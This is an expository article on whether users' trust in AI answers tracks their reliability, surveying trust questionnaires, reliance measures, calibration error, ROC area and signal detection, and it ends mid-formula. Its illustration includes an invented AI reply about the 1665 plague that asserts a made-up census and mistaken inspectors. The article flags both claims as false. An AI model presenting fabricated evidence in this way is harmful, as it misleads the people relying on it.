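# Trust calibration for AI outputs: does users' trust track the reliability of the arguments they are given?

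## What it means for trust to track reliability

Trust calibration is how closely people's trust in a source matches its reliability, meaning how often it is right. Psychologists and engineers first studied it in pilots, ships' crews and factory operators who worked with automatic controls. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have since made it a problem for many more people. Their written answers are not always sound, so readers have to decide how much to accept.

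In an invented exchange, a teacher preparing a lesson asks an AI assistant how many people died in the Great Plague of London of 1665–66, and whether the official count is right. The assistant replies in one smooth paragraph, giving the official count of plague deaths as 68,596. It says that physicians inspected the corpses, and that a small bribe could make them write down some other disease. It says families had good reason to pay, since the authorities shut up a plague house for forty days with everyone inside. It adds that recorded deaths from other causes rose far above their usual level in the same months, and that censuses the city held before and after the epidemic differed by about 100,000. It concludes that about 100,000 people died and that the official count is some 30,000 too low.

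Two of these five claims are false. The inspectors were "searchers", typically poor, illiterate old women appointed by the parishes, and nobody held a census. The other three claims are true, and as far as historians can tell, so is the conclusion.

### What can be right, and what a study can record

A claim (also called a detail) is a single checkable statement within an argument. A fact-checker would pass three of the reply's five claims. Whether the conclusion follows from the claims is a separate question. If all five were true, it would follow well enough. Without the two false ones, the rest still give good reason to think the official count is too low, but they don't show by how much, because only the census supported the figure of 100,000. The mistake about physicians matters far less, since John Graunt, who studied the death records at the time, thought that a cup of ale and a doubled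 fee would sway a searcher too.

The conclusion, or more broadly the overall account that the claims support, has to be judged separately from the claims. Here the conclusion is true, although the assistant invented the only claim that could have established its figure. Conversely, if the assistant had made only the three true claims and concluded that 200,000 people died, all three would pass a fact-check but the answer would be wrong by a factor of two.

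Researchers could also measure the teacher's response in three ways. They could ask her how far she trusts the answer, where trust means a person's willingness to accept what the AI says. They could observe her reliance, which is whether she adopts 100,000 for her lesson, moves her own figure part of the way towards it or ignores it. Or they could measure belief change by asking for her estimate before and after she reads the reply and taking the difference. These measures can disagree. She might say that she doesn't trust chatbots and leave the figure out of her lesson, but still have moved her own estimate from 70,000 to 95,000.

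Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, distinguish reported trust from trusting behaviour, and they count belief updating as behaviour. They point out that other researchers often discuss belief updating as persuasion, so two literatures can measure nearly the same quantity under different names. There is still some reason to keep persuasion separate from trust, because a reader who thinks little of a source can find its argument convincing on the merits, and her belief then changes by more than her trust in the source would explain.

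Some philosophers object to speaking of trust in AI at all. They hold that trust depends on good will, which machines lack, so people can rely on an assistant only in the way they rely on a chair. Everett and colleagues reply that people do treat AI systems as things they can trust, whether or not they should. The objection matters little for calibration, because someone can accept an assistant's claim about plague deaths without taking a view of its motives. But people who say they trust an AI may mean that it seems sincere or well-meaning, and no one can tell from an error rate whether that kind of trust is deserved.

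### Calibration and discrimination

If an assistant is right six times in ten, a reader who gives each of its answers a 60 per cent chance of being right is calibrated. A reader who gives each answer a 90 per cent chance overtrusts the assistant, and one who gives each a 30 per cent chance undertrusts it. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) applies calibration to people in this way, comparing how likely they think a model's answers are to be correct with how often those answers are correct.

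A calibrated reader may still be unable to pick out a single wrong answer. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, make this point about the confidence scores that models attach to their own answers. A model that is right 60 per cent of the time and gives every answer a score of 0.6 is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't separate right answers from wrong ones. *The ACUTE Protocol* (2026) observes that a common calibration score does not distinguish such a model from an oracle that is certain of every right answer and rejects every wrong one. Like the model, a calibrated reader may lack discrimination, which is giving more trust to right outputs than to wrong ones, whatever the average level of trust.

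A made-up example shows why a reader needs both calibration and discrimination. An assistant gives ten answers, six right and four wrong. Anna gives each answer a 60 per cent chance of being right. Ben gives the six right ones 95 per cent and the four wrong ones 65. Anna is calibrated but has no discrimination, because she rates right and wrong answers the same. Ben has perfect discrimination, because he rates every right answer above every wrong one, but his average is 83 per cent, so he overtrusts the assistant badly. If he acts on whatever he thinks is more likely true than not, he acts on all four errors. Anna at least knows that she should check before doing anything important.

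Now suppose a third reader starts out 90 per cent confident in every answer, sees a warning that AI makes mistakes, and drops to 60 per cent for every answer. Because six of the ten answers are correct, she is now perfectly calibrated, but she still can't tell which four are wrong. Her lower confidence is a real gain if it leads her to check an encyclopedia. However, a trial that reported only the improved calibration would not show that she had also become more doubtful of the six correct answers.

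Research on AI advice often defines the errors case by case. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Appropriate reliance requires the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect and act on the difference. On this view, someone who follows every recommendation of a very accurate system will do well but is merely complying. Appropriate reliance in this sense is close to discrimination, expressed in behaviour, but over-reliance is not quite the same as overtrust. A person who accepts the one wrong answer from a source that is right nineteen times in twenty has over-relied on that occasion, yet her trust may have been at the right level, and perhaps nothing in the answer could have warned her. The number of errors a reader accepts is therefore a poor measure of her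 judgement unless one also counts the correct answers she accepted or rejected.

### From autopilots to arguments

These distinctions predate chatbots. *The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019) traces the idea of calibrated trust, an exact correspondence between a user's trust and a system's capabilities, to work by Muir in 1987. Ten years later, Parasuraman and Riley distinguished misuse, disuse and abuse of automation. Misuse is relying on automation too much, which leads to poor monitoring and biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting it, commonly because of false alarms. Abuse is when designers and managers automate a job without regard for the people left to run it, which can lead to both misuse and disuse.

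They argued that disuse often begins when a designer forgets the base rate, or how rare the danger is. Imagine an engine fault that occurs on one flight in a thousand, and an alarm that always detects it but also sounds on one healthy flight in a hundred. The crew will hear about ten false alarms for every true one. If they come to assume that each alarm is false, they will usually be right, but they will miss the fault when it comes. So how a person should respond to an alarm depends on the stakes as well as on how likely the alarm is to be true.

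*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) brought this work together with research on trust between people. It opens with cases of too much trust and too little. Pilots who trusted their autopilot did not take over even as it crashed their Airbus A320. When the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills, by contrast, rejected automatic controllers and lost much of their benefit. Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour, with an intention in between. Trust can fail to lead to reliance at several points. An operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on, or find that switching it on takes more effort than it saves.

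They plot the system's capability on the horizontal axis and the person's trust on the vertical axis. Trust is well placed on the diagonal, where the two match. Above the diagonal is overtrust, which leads to misuse. Below it is what they call distrust and later writers often call undertrust, which leads to disuse. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. If a system goes from poor to excellent and the operator's trust barely changes, resolution is low. Resolution is a precursor of discrimination. Specificity concerns what the trust attaches to. An operator may trust the whole machine, or one mode of it and not another, and may or may not adjust that trust from one moment to the next.

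Specificity carries over to written arguments fairly well. The teacher could trust the assistant more on dates than on causes. She could also trust some of its strategies (ways of arguing, such as citing statistics, telling a story or appealing to fear) more than others. Other ideas about trust in automation carry over less well. An alarm is right or wrong when it sounds, and a number is off by some amount, whereas the plague reply is right in three places and wrong in two. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) lists partial correctness among the reasons older measures of overreliance work less well for language models, along with the models' conversational manner and the range of topics they cover. A system that will discuss anything can seem competent at everything, but a good record on recipes is little evidence that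 it is reliable on seventeenth-century mortality.

Feedback, which means learning the right answer after deciding, is also scarcer. A pilot who checks the engine gets it quickly, but the teacher may never learn that there was no census. Lee and See held that trust draws on information about a system's performance, its process (how it works) and its purpose (why its designers built it). Without feedback, the teacher has little information about performance. The five claims look like information about process, but the model may not have used them to reach its figure.

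An argument has one advantage over an alarm because it gives the reader something to inspect. She can look up the searchers, or notice that the number depends on a single claim. Whether this makes her trust more accurate depends on what she already knows and how much time she has. The reasons also come from the same program that may be wrong about the conclusion.

### Why the usual cues cost so little

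When readers can't check a claim, they judge it by how it is presented. This is reasonable when the claim comes from a person. Someone who can give an exact figure and name a source has usually looked the matter up, and an expert who speaks with confidence risks their reputation if they are wrong. Fluency, detail, a confident tone and citations all take knowledge or effort, so claims that have them tend to be right.

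A language model breaks much of that link. It produces text from patterns in other text, and produces false sentences in the same way as true ones. It can give an exact figure as easily as a vague one, and cite a book that doesn't exist as easily as one that does. In the teacher's reply, the sentence about the census reads just as well as the sentence about the forty days. Ibrahim and colleagues describe citations, orderly structure and assertive phrasing as a mimicry of experts, and warn that readers mistake polish for reliability. Among their examples is a court brief in which practising lawyers cited six cases that a language model had made up.

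A cue helps only to the extent that it appears more often with right answers than with wrong ones. For example, Yona and colleagues note that a model that hedges every answer equally could be calibrated overall but give the user no information about any particular answer. They propose that models express doubt about an answer when they would probably give a conflicting one if asked again. That might make a confident tone more informative, but errors about which the model is consistently confident would still sound like its correct answers. Detail and citations may carry some information with some models on some subjects, but a reader can't assume they signal reliability the way she is used to with people.

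### Three questions

A second version of the reply the teacher received could be identical except that the two censuses differ by 200,000 and the conclusion changes to match. It would be as fluent, detailed and confident as the original, but its conclusion would be false. If she would trust both versions equally, her trust does not track the difference between them, even if its general level is sensible.

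To measure whether trust tracks reliability, researchers need replies whose correctness they know in advance and a formula that separates calibration from discrimination. They also have to choose whether to score the claims, the reasoning step or the conclusion.

An average over many readers and replies may also hide differences among them. Persuasion experiments usually report a persuasion effect, the average shift of belief towards the AI's position compared with a control group. The same average can come from readers who were persuaded only by sound arguments or from readers who were persuaded by any argument. The truth advantage, how much more people are persuaded by arguments for true positions than by arguments for false ones, separates those two groups. But it is also an average, so it can hide that readers who are careful about statistics may be careless about stories.

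The last question is why someone who doubts the details may still accept the overall account. The teacher might know about the searchers, doubt what the reply says about the physicians, find the censuses unlikely too, and still write the assistant's total on the board. She would be right by luck if she had the original reply, but with the altered one she would be keeping the figure of 200,000 after rejecting the only evidence for it.

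## How trust calibration is measured

After choosing questions with known answers, researchers must decide how to score a reader's trust or reliance. They can use several measures, and the same reader can do well on one and badly on another.

### Trust questionnaires

In a trust questionnaire, people rate how far they agree with statements about a system, and the researcher averages the ratings. Psychologists wrote the older scales for machines in general, while newer ones are about language models. In *Development and validation of a scale assessing perceived trustworthiness*, Yankouskaya, Barajeeh and colleagues tested an eight-item scale called PT-LLM-8 on 752 users in the United Kingdom. Each person rated the language model they mainly used for truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy, transparency, accountability and compliance with the law. The scale is meant to measure perceived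 trustworthiness, a judgement about the system's qualities, which the team distinguishes from trust. They also describe the Trust-In-LLMs Index, a short scale that separates feeling close to a model from being ready to rely on it. Another scale they describe, the Trust of Automated Systems Test, combines how well people think they understand a system with how well they expect it to perform.

Ratings on the eight items of PT-LLM-8 were closely correlated. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of consistency between items that usually runs from 0 to 1, was 0.90, so researchers can reasonably combine the items into one score. But this consistency is not evidence that the ratings are accurate. People who rated their model highly for truthfulness also tended to rate it highly for privacy and legal compliance, which few users can check, and a good general impression of the model would produce the same pattern.

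The score also covers all the answers the model has given the user. If the teacher rates her assistant 4 out of 5, the rating doesn't show whether she trusts its right answers more than its wrong ones. It can't show overtrust either, because 4 out of 5 doesn't mean she expects the assistant to be right 80 per cent of the time. Questionnaires work better for comparing groups of people, or the same people before and after some event.

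Reported trust is also a fairly weak guide to behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied more on the AI did follow its advice more often, but the correlation was only 0.425, which means reported reliance accounted for about 18 per cent of the variation in how often they followed the advice. Reported reliance was even less correlated with how often they used the AI's explanations (0.26), and people who made more use of the underlying evidence tended to report relying on the AI less.

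Trust and reliance can differ for several reasons. Yankouskaya and colleagues note that people may keep using a system they consider untrustworthy because they have no alternative, while others who are slow to trust anything may hold back from using a system they think well of. Ibrahim and colleagues add that people may rely on a system to save time or effort. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier findings that people accept advice despite reservations about its source, and that they examine an AI's reasoning less when they agree with its conclusion. The mismatch is sometimes a good sign, because a questionnaire measures trust in the system overall, while a decision concerns one answer. A teacher who trusts her AI assistant overall should still reject a claim she knows is false.

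Even a perfect correlation between trust and reliance would show only that more trusting people follow more advice, not that anyone follows advice more often when it is right.

### Agreement, switching and weight of advice

The simplest measure of reliance is the agreement fraction:

agreement fraction = decisions that match the AI's advice ÷ all decisions

A researcher needs only final answers to calculate it, but a match doesn't prove that the advice had any influence. Suppose two readers each end up agreeing with an assistant on 90 questions out of 100. The first had the same answer as the assistant on 85 of them before seeing its advice, and changed her mind on 5 of the other 15. The second started with the same answer on 50 and changed his mind on 40 of the other 50. Their agreement fractions are identical, although he gave way far more often than she did. The switch fraction separates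 them:

switch fraction = decisions changed to match the AI ÷ decisions on which person and AI first disagreed

The agreement fraction is the share of a person's final answers that match the AI's advice. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person changes to the AI's answer, so researchers have to record what people thought before they saw the advice. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) did this with 249 people answering multiple-choice logic questions. Participants first answered each question alone, then saw the AI's choice and could change their own. In every batch of six questions, the researchers made the advice right on four and misleading on two. A participant who copied every answer would have had an agreement fraction of 1, and also a switch fraction of 1 if she had ever disagreed at first. Both figures would have been the same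 if the advice had been right on all six questions or on none, because neither formula takes account of correctness.

He and colleagues therefore also calculated accuracy after initial disagreement, which is the share of disagreements that ended in a right answer. This measure takes correctness into account, but like other combined scores, it puts two kinds of error into one number. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows how this can mislead. Adding explanations to an AI's advice raised a combined score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Yet people overrode wrong advice in 40.0 per cent of cases without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, a difference well within chance. The effect of explanations on how often people followed advice also did not depend on whether the advice was right. If most of the advice is right, people can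 raise such a score just by following more of it.

For numerical answers, researchers use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

The teacher first estimated 70,000 plague deaths and moved to 95,000 after the assistant proposed 100,000. She moved 25,000 of the 30,000 between her first estimate and the advice, which gives a weight of 0.83. Raees and Papangelis invert this fraction in their appendix, which would make a larger value mean less movement. The formula is undefined if her first estimate equals the advice, because the denominator is then zero. The weight also doesn't depend on whether the advice is correct. If she had read the altered reply, which gave 200,000 deaths, and moved to about 178,000, the weight would still have been 0.83.

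If readers don't give an answer before seeing the advice, the agreement fraction is the only one of these measures that researchers can calculate. They can't distinguish a reader who was persuaded from one who already agreed, or a reader who resisted a false claim from one who never considered it. Adding a control group that gets no advice lets them estimate the average effect of the advice, but not which people changed their minds or whether the same people did so for both good and bad advice.

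Asking people for their own answer before they see the AI's advice may change how they respond to it. In an earlier experiment by Buçinca and others, described by He and colleagues, making people decide first and similar measures reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did. A study that records a first answer may therefore find less over-reliance than there is among people who open a chatbot before they have formed a view.

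### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

In 2023, Schemmer and colleagues proposed a separate measure for each of the two kinds of error. Both measures use only cases in which either the person or the AI, but not both, was right at first.

relative AI reliance = cases in which the person switches to the right answer ÷ cases in which the person was first wrong and the AI right

relative self-reliance = cases in which the person keeps the right answer ÷ cases in which the person was first right and the AI wrong

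Someone who always adopts the AI's answer scores 1 for accepting right advice and 0 for resisting wrong advice. Someone who never changes her mind scores 0 and 1, and someone who switches at random three times in ten scores 0.3 and 0.7. Each pair adds up to 1, so a sum above 1 indicates that people can tell right advice from wrong. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed ten datasets with more than 41,000 human judgements, on tasks that ranged from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting deepfakes. When people disagreed with the AI, they adopted its answer 34 per cent of the time if it was right and kept their own 80 per cent of the time if it was wrong, which gives a sum of 1.14. They could tell right advice from wrong, but only slightly, and most of their success in resisting bad advice came from a general tendency to resist advice.

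A study that reports only relative AI reliance or only relative self-reliance can hide a trade-off between them. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) tested explanations that included examples and explanations that only identified the features behind the AI's decision. Relative AI reliance was between 0.3 and 32.9 per cent higher with examples than with features alone, but relative self-reliance was between 1.0 and 24.6 per cent lower with examples than with no explanation. The ranges are wide and the comparison groups differ, so these figures don't show the net effect. They do suggest that examples made people more willing to accept advice whether or not it was right.

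Both measures leave out cases in which the person and the AI start with the same wrong answer. This is a serious gap for the study of arguments, because an assistant that agrees with a reader's mistake and gives new reasons for it may make the reader more confident without changing either measure.

These measures can also rest on very few cases. In the study by He and colleagues, two of the six answers in each batch were misleading. A participant therefore had at most two chances per batch to hold firm against bad advice, and a question counted only if she had first answered it correctly. Her relative self-reliance for that batch could be 0, 0.5 or 1, or could not be calculated if she had first answered both questions wrong. Averages over many participants are steadier, but a researcher can't say much about any one participant.

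### Which measures studies use

In their April 2026 review of measurement constructs, Raees and Papangelis counted the measures used in 22 experiments on appropriate reliance. They found the experiments among 729 search results, mostly from 2023 to 2025.

| Measure | Studies, out of 22 |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of final decisions | 16 |
| Over-reliance | 13 |
| Relative AI reliance | 10 |
| Relative self-reliance | 9 |
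| Under-reliance | 8 |
| Agreement fraction | 8 |
| Switch fraction | 8 |
| Accuracy after initial disagreement | 5 |
| Weight of advice | 1 |

Twenty of the studies also used ratings. Eight asked people how confident they were in their decisions, five used a Trust in Automation questionnaire, and four asked for a simple trust rating. Twenty studies had people decide, see the advice and then decide again. The reviewers identify three views in the field. Ten studies took what the reviewers call the traditional view and compared the final decision with the advice. Another ten took the view behind relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance, and two looked at whether the technology's influence on people was beneficial or harmful.

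Raees and Papangelis left out studies that measured only accuracy, agreement or switching, so the 22 they included are among the more careful ones and make the field as a whole look better than it is. Even so, five of the thirteen that measured over-reliance did not measure under-reliance, although an intervention that makes people reject everything would eliminate over-reliance.

The same name can also stand for different quantities. Over-reliance earlier meant accepting incorrect advice, but the appendix to the review defines it as the number of right first answers that people changed to wrong ones, divided by all initial disagreements with the AI. Suppose a person always adopts the AI's answer and initially disagrees with it on 50 questions. If the AI is right on 40 of them and she is right on the other 10, her over-reliance by this formula is 0.20. If a better AI is right on 45 and she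 is right on 5, her over-reliance falls to 0.10, even though she still adopts every answer.

The reviewers' list does not include calibration error, area under the curve or any measure from signal detection theory. Researchers could derive a signal detection measure from relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. Measuring calibration in the strict sense requires readers to state how likely each of the AI's answers is to be right.

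### Expected calibration error

Once readers have given a probability for each answer, the researcher sorts the answers into groups by that probability, for instance all those between 80 and 90 per cent. In each group, she takes the gap between the average probability and the share of answers that were in fact right. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the size of the groups:

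calibration error = sum over groups of (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |average confidence − share right|

Suppose that 80 of an assistant's 100 answers are right. User A is 80 per cent confident in every answer, so all the answers fall into one group. Her average confidence and the share right are both 0.80, so her calibration error is 0. User B is 90 per cent confident in the right answers and 60 per cent confident in the wrong ones. His first group holds the 80 right answers, with a gap of 0.10 between his confidence and the share right. His second holds the 20 wrong answers, with a gap of 0.60. Weighting each gap by its group's share of the answers gives a calibration error of 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.20.

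User A scores perfectly on this measure and User B scores poorly, even though he, like Ben in the earlier example, has identified every wrong answer. His fault is easier to fix. If someone told him that his "90 per cent" answers were always right and his "60 per cent" answers always wrong, he could correct his numbers and score perfectly on this measure too. No such correction would help User A tell right answers from wrong ones, because she has given every answer the same number.

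Calibration error also depends on how the researcher groups the answers. If she puts all of User B's answers into a single group, his average confidence is 84 per cent against a success rate of 80, and his calibration error falls from 0.20 to 0.04 because his underconfidence about right answers cancels most of his overconfidence about wrong ones. Very small groups can inflate the error instead. If a perfectly calibrated reader gives five answers 80 per cent each, often three or five of them will be right instead of four, and chance alone produces an average gap of about 0.13. Calibration error is therefore more useful for a large body of judgements, as in the study of user confidence against model accuracy, than for one person who has read a handful of replies.

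### Area under the ROC curve

To measure User B's skill, a researcher can ignore the numbers themselves and look at their order. She takes every possible pair made up of one right answer and one wrong answer, and counts how often the right one received more trust:

area under the curve = (pairs in which the right answer got more trust + half the tied pairs) ÷ all pairs

The name comes from the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. To draw it, the researcher assumes that the user accepts every answer above some level of trust, then lowers that level step by step and plots the share of right answers accepted against the share of wrong answers accepted. The area under the curve is 0.5 for a user who can't tell right answers from wrong ones and 1 for a user who trusts every right answer more than every wrong one. With 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, there are 1,600 pairs of one right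 and one wrong answer. User B trusts the right answer more in every pair and scores 1. User A trusts both answers equally in every pair and scores 0.5.

Discrimination depends only on the order of users' trust ratings, so asking users to rate their trust from 1 to 7 after each answer works as well as asking for probabilities. A cruder measure subtracts average trust in wrong answers from average trust in right ones. Research on misleading explanations calls this difference the trust miscalibration gap.

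Neither figure measures the level of trust. A reader who gave every right answer a 3 per cent chance of being correct and every wrong answer a 2 per cent chance would have an area of 1, but she would never act on anything the assistant told her.

Pooling different people's ratings can also make them seem to distinguish right answers from wrong ones when no individual's ratings do. Suppose one reader rates every answer 9 out of 10 and happens to see eight right answers and two wrong ones, while another rates every answer 3 and sees two right and eight wrong. Each reader's ratings have an area of 0.5, but pooling all twenty gives an area of 0.80. Researchers can avoid this by calculating the area for each person first.

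### Sensitivity and bias

Researchers often know only whether people accepted or rejected an argument. Signal detection theory lets them separate discrimination from a general tendency to accept. *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation* applies it to true and false information. Accepting a true item is a hit, rejecting a true item is a miss, accepting a false item is a false alarm, and rejecting a false item is a correct rejection.

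In the standard model, each argument leaves the reader with some impression of how sound it is. Sound arguments make a stronger impression on average, but the two sets overlap, and the reader accepts whatever passes her threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages. Bias, written c, is how far her threshold lies from the midpoint between them. If H is the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate,

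d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so that 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent about 1. A reader who can't tell sound from unsound has a d′ of 0. A negative c means that she leans towards accepting, and a positive one that she leans towards rejecting.

A warning about AI errors can make readers accept fewer arguments without making them better at telling sound ones from unsound ones. Suppose readers accept 80 per cent of sound arguments and 50 per cent of unsound ones before the warning, and 60 and 28 per cent after it. Their ability to tell the two apart, d′, is about 0.84 both before (0.84 − 0) and after (0.25 − (−0.58)), but their threshold for accepting an argument, c, rises from −0.42 to +0.16. Other measures change in ways that could be mistaken for better judgement. Acceptance of unsound arguments falls by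 almost half, the gap between the two acceptance rates grows from 30 points to 32, and, if readers see equal numbers of each, the share of accepted arguments that are sound rises from 62 per cent to 68. A higher threshold excludes proportionally more of the unsound arguments because fewer of them made a strong impression to begin with.

A change in bias can still be useful. Berger and colleagues treat advice-taking as signal detection, with the rate of following right advice as H and the rate of following wrong advice as F. Their pooled figures of 34 and 20 per cent give a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about 0.63, which means weak discrimination and a strong reluctance to change one's mind. They then work out how often people end up right on yes-or-no questions if people and AI make their errors independently:

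final accuracy = P × A + P × (1 − A) × (1 − F) + (1 − P) × A × H

P is how often the person is right alone, and A is how often the AI is right. The three terms cover the cases in which both are right, the person keeps a right answer despite wrong advice, and the person drops a wrong answer for right advice. In one of the datasets, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51 per cent of the time and the AI 87 per cent. With those accuracies, someone who followed advice at the pooled rates would be right about 64 per cent of the time, while someone who copied every AI answer would be right 87 per cent of the time without telling right advice from wrong. Where the AI is much more accurate than the person, a reader may gain more from accepting advice more readily than from any likely improvement in telling right advice from wrong.

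The two formulas assume that impressions of sound and unsound arguments follow normal curves of equal width. If they don't, d′ can change when only the threshold has moved, and a researcher may see an improvement that isn't there or miss a real one. Also, if a reader accepts every sound argument or rejects every unsound one, z is infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), which tested whether people could tell AI teammates from human ones, used the log-linear correction for this problem. The correction usually adds half a case to the number accepted and one to the total, so ten out of ten becomes 10.5 out of 11.

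That correction does little for a study with very few items. *Investigation of relation between cyber hygiene and news veracity judgements* used four true news items and two false ones, and describes its estimates of d′ and c as only approximate, since a person judging two items can get only none, half or all of them right. It also reports a c of −0.23 as a tendency to call news false. The sign has the opposite meaning there because the study counted spotting a false item as a hit, so interpreting c requires knowing what counted as a hit.

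When people give ratings, researchers must also decide which ratings count as acceptance. *Specific media literacy tips improve AI-generated visual misinformation discernment* counted any rating from six to ten, so a hesitant six and a confident ten were treated the same. Using the area under the curve would have preserved the difference between them.

### What a study of arguments has to record

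Raees and Papangelis note that few researchers have worked on measures for generated text, which often has no single correct version. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend using controlled studies with planted errors to record which parts of an answer people accept, and to plot how often people rely on answers against how often those answers are correct.

For the plague reply, markers should assess the five claims, the reasoning and the total separately, without knowing which version the researchers expect readers to believe. Readers should see either the original or an altered version that matches it in length, tone and detail. Otherwise, they might prefer the sound version because it is better written. Each argument also needs a label for its strategy, such as statistics or stories, so that the researchers can calculate sensitivity separately for each.

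The researchers need each reader to estimate the death toll before and after she sees the reply, and to give a probability that the assistant's total is right. They also need to ask how much she trusts each claim, because she may accept the total despite doubting the details. Asking about the claims before her final estimate may make her more careful, so some readers should give that estimate first. It also helps to record whether she looked anything up, because rejecting the census after searching for it shows a different ability from rejecting it as implausible.

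Studies also need a large number of judgements. If the warning trial above had collected 200 independent judgements of each kind of argument before the warning and 200 after it, the margin of error on the change in d′ would be about ±0.37. Sensitivity could then have improved by a fair amount even though the measured value stayed near 0.84. A study of four strategies with 200 judgements of sound arguments and 200 of unsound arguments for each strategy would need 1,600 judgements, or 200 readers judging eight arguments each. The arguments should vary from reader to reader. If all 200 read the same misleading statistic, researchers can't tell whether people are poor judges of statistics or that one happened to be convincing.

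## How an average persuasion effect can hide failure on one strategy

A researcher who knows the strategy of every argument, and whether it was sound, can break the average persuasion effect into parts:

persuasion effect = sum over strategies of w × [p × S + (1 − p) × U]

Here w is the share of all arguments that use a given strategy, and p is the share of those that are sound. S is how far the sound ones shift belief on average, and U is how far the unsound ones do. If the AI uses each strategy as often for true positions as for false ones, the truth advantage breaks up in a similar way:

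truth advantage = sum over strategies of w × (S − U)

S − U is the truth advantage on one strategy. If it is negative, readers do worse than chance, because the unsound arguments persuade them more than the sound ones.

The formula for the truth advantage treats every argument for a true position as sound and every argument for a false one as unsound, which is a simplification. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss reasoning questions with an AI that was told which answer to defend. In one of their experiments, the AI made a false statement in 4.8 per cent of the conversations where it defended the right answer. Most of these statements were wrong details in otherwise correct arguments.

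### An example with two strategies

In this invented example, an AI uses either statistics or emotional appeals to argue, and half the arguments of each kind are sound. The figures show how many points beliefs shift on a 100-point scale.

| | Sound | Unsound | Persuasion effect | Truth advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics | 8 | 12 | 10 | −4 |
| Emotional appeals | 12 | 2 | 7 | +10 |
| Both, used equally | 10 | 7 | 8.5 | +3 |
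| Both, 90% statistics | 8.4 | 11 | 9.7 | −2.6 |

A study that used the two strategies equally would find a truth advantage of +3, which could be taken to mean that readers favour sound arguments. That is true on average, but when the AI cites statistics, bad arguments move readers 50% further than good ones. This may be because a writer who invents a figure can make it as striking as they like, while an honest writer has to use the real one.

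The average would also mislead anyone trying to help these readers. A warning about emotional manipulation would address the strategy they already handle well, and might send them towards the one they handle badly.

### Cancelling, pooling and a changing mix

Readers lose 4 points on statistics but gain 10 on emotional appeals, so their average of +3 hides the failure on statistics. Readers with an advantage of +3 on both strategies would have the same average, even though they have no particular problem judging statistics.

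The persuasion effect of 8.5 hides more, because it pools true and false positions. It would still be 8.5 if readers moved 17 points for unsound arguments and not at all for sound ones. Pooling can also make two studies of the same readers report different effects. If the AI defends only true positions in one study and only false ones in the other, the first will report an effect of 10 and the second an effect of 7.

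The average also depends on the mix of strategies, which can shift between the test and everyday use. If statistics make up 90 per cent of the arguments, the truth advantage becomes 0.9 × (−4) + 0.1 × 10 = −2.6, even though readers respond to each strategy as before. The average turns negative once statistics exceed about 71 per cent of the arguments.

The mix of strategies is unlikely to stay as the researchers set it, because people who want to persuade will choose whatever works. In the example, statistics shift belief by 10 points on average and emotional appeals by 7, so a company that trained its model only to change minds would push it towards statistics. The persuasion effect would rise from 8.5 to 9.7 while the truth advantage turned negative. A similar shift towards one strategy could easily happen with real models. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*,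 Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) gave models one of eight strategies at random for conversations about British politics, and models told to offer facts and evidence persuaded people most. A campaign that knew this would have good reason to use that instruction far more than one time in eight.

Political scientists meet the same problem in conjoint experiments, in which people choose between profiles, such as invented election candidates, whose attributes the researcher varies at random. Researchers usually report the average marginal component effect, which is how much one attribute changes the chance that people choose a profile. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) defines this effect as an average over the joint distribution of all the other attributes. If being a veteran helps a conservative candidate more than a liberal one, the average effect of being a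 veteran depends on what share of the candidates the researcher made conservative.

The average can also be misleading when the AI uses different strategies for true and false positions. The models that Jones and colleagues studied used mathematics more often when defending the right answer. Suppose readers can't tell sound arguments from unsound ones, so statistics always move them 10 points and emotional appeals always move them 4. If the AI uses statistics in 80 per cent of its arguments for true positions and 20 per cent of its arguments for false ones, and emotional appeals in the rest, the true positions gain 8.8 points and the false ones 5.2. The overall truth advantage is 3.6 points, even though it is zero within each strategy.

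I think that advantage is real as long as the AI keeps using statistics more often for true positions than for false ones, because statistics are then a useful sign that a position is true. But readers would lose the advantage with an AI that used statistics equally for both.

### How many trials each cell needs

The obvious remedy is to report S and U separately for every strategy. Each combination of a strategy with sound or unsound arguments is then a cell of its own, and the cells quickly become small. The standard error, which measures how far chance alone tends to move a result, is for the difference between two cells

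standard error = standard deviation × √(2 ÷ n)

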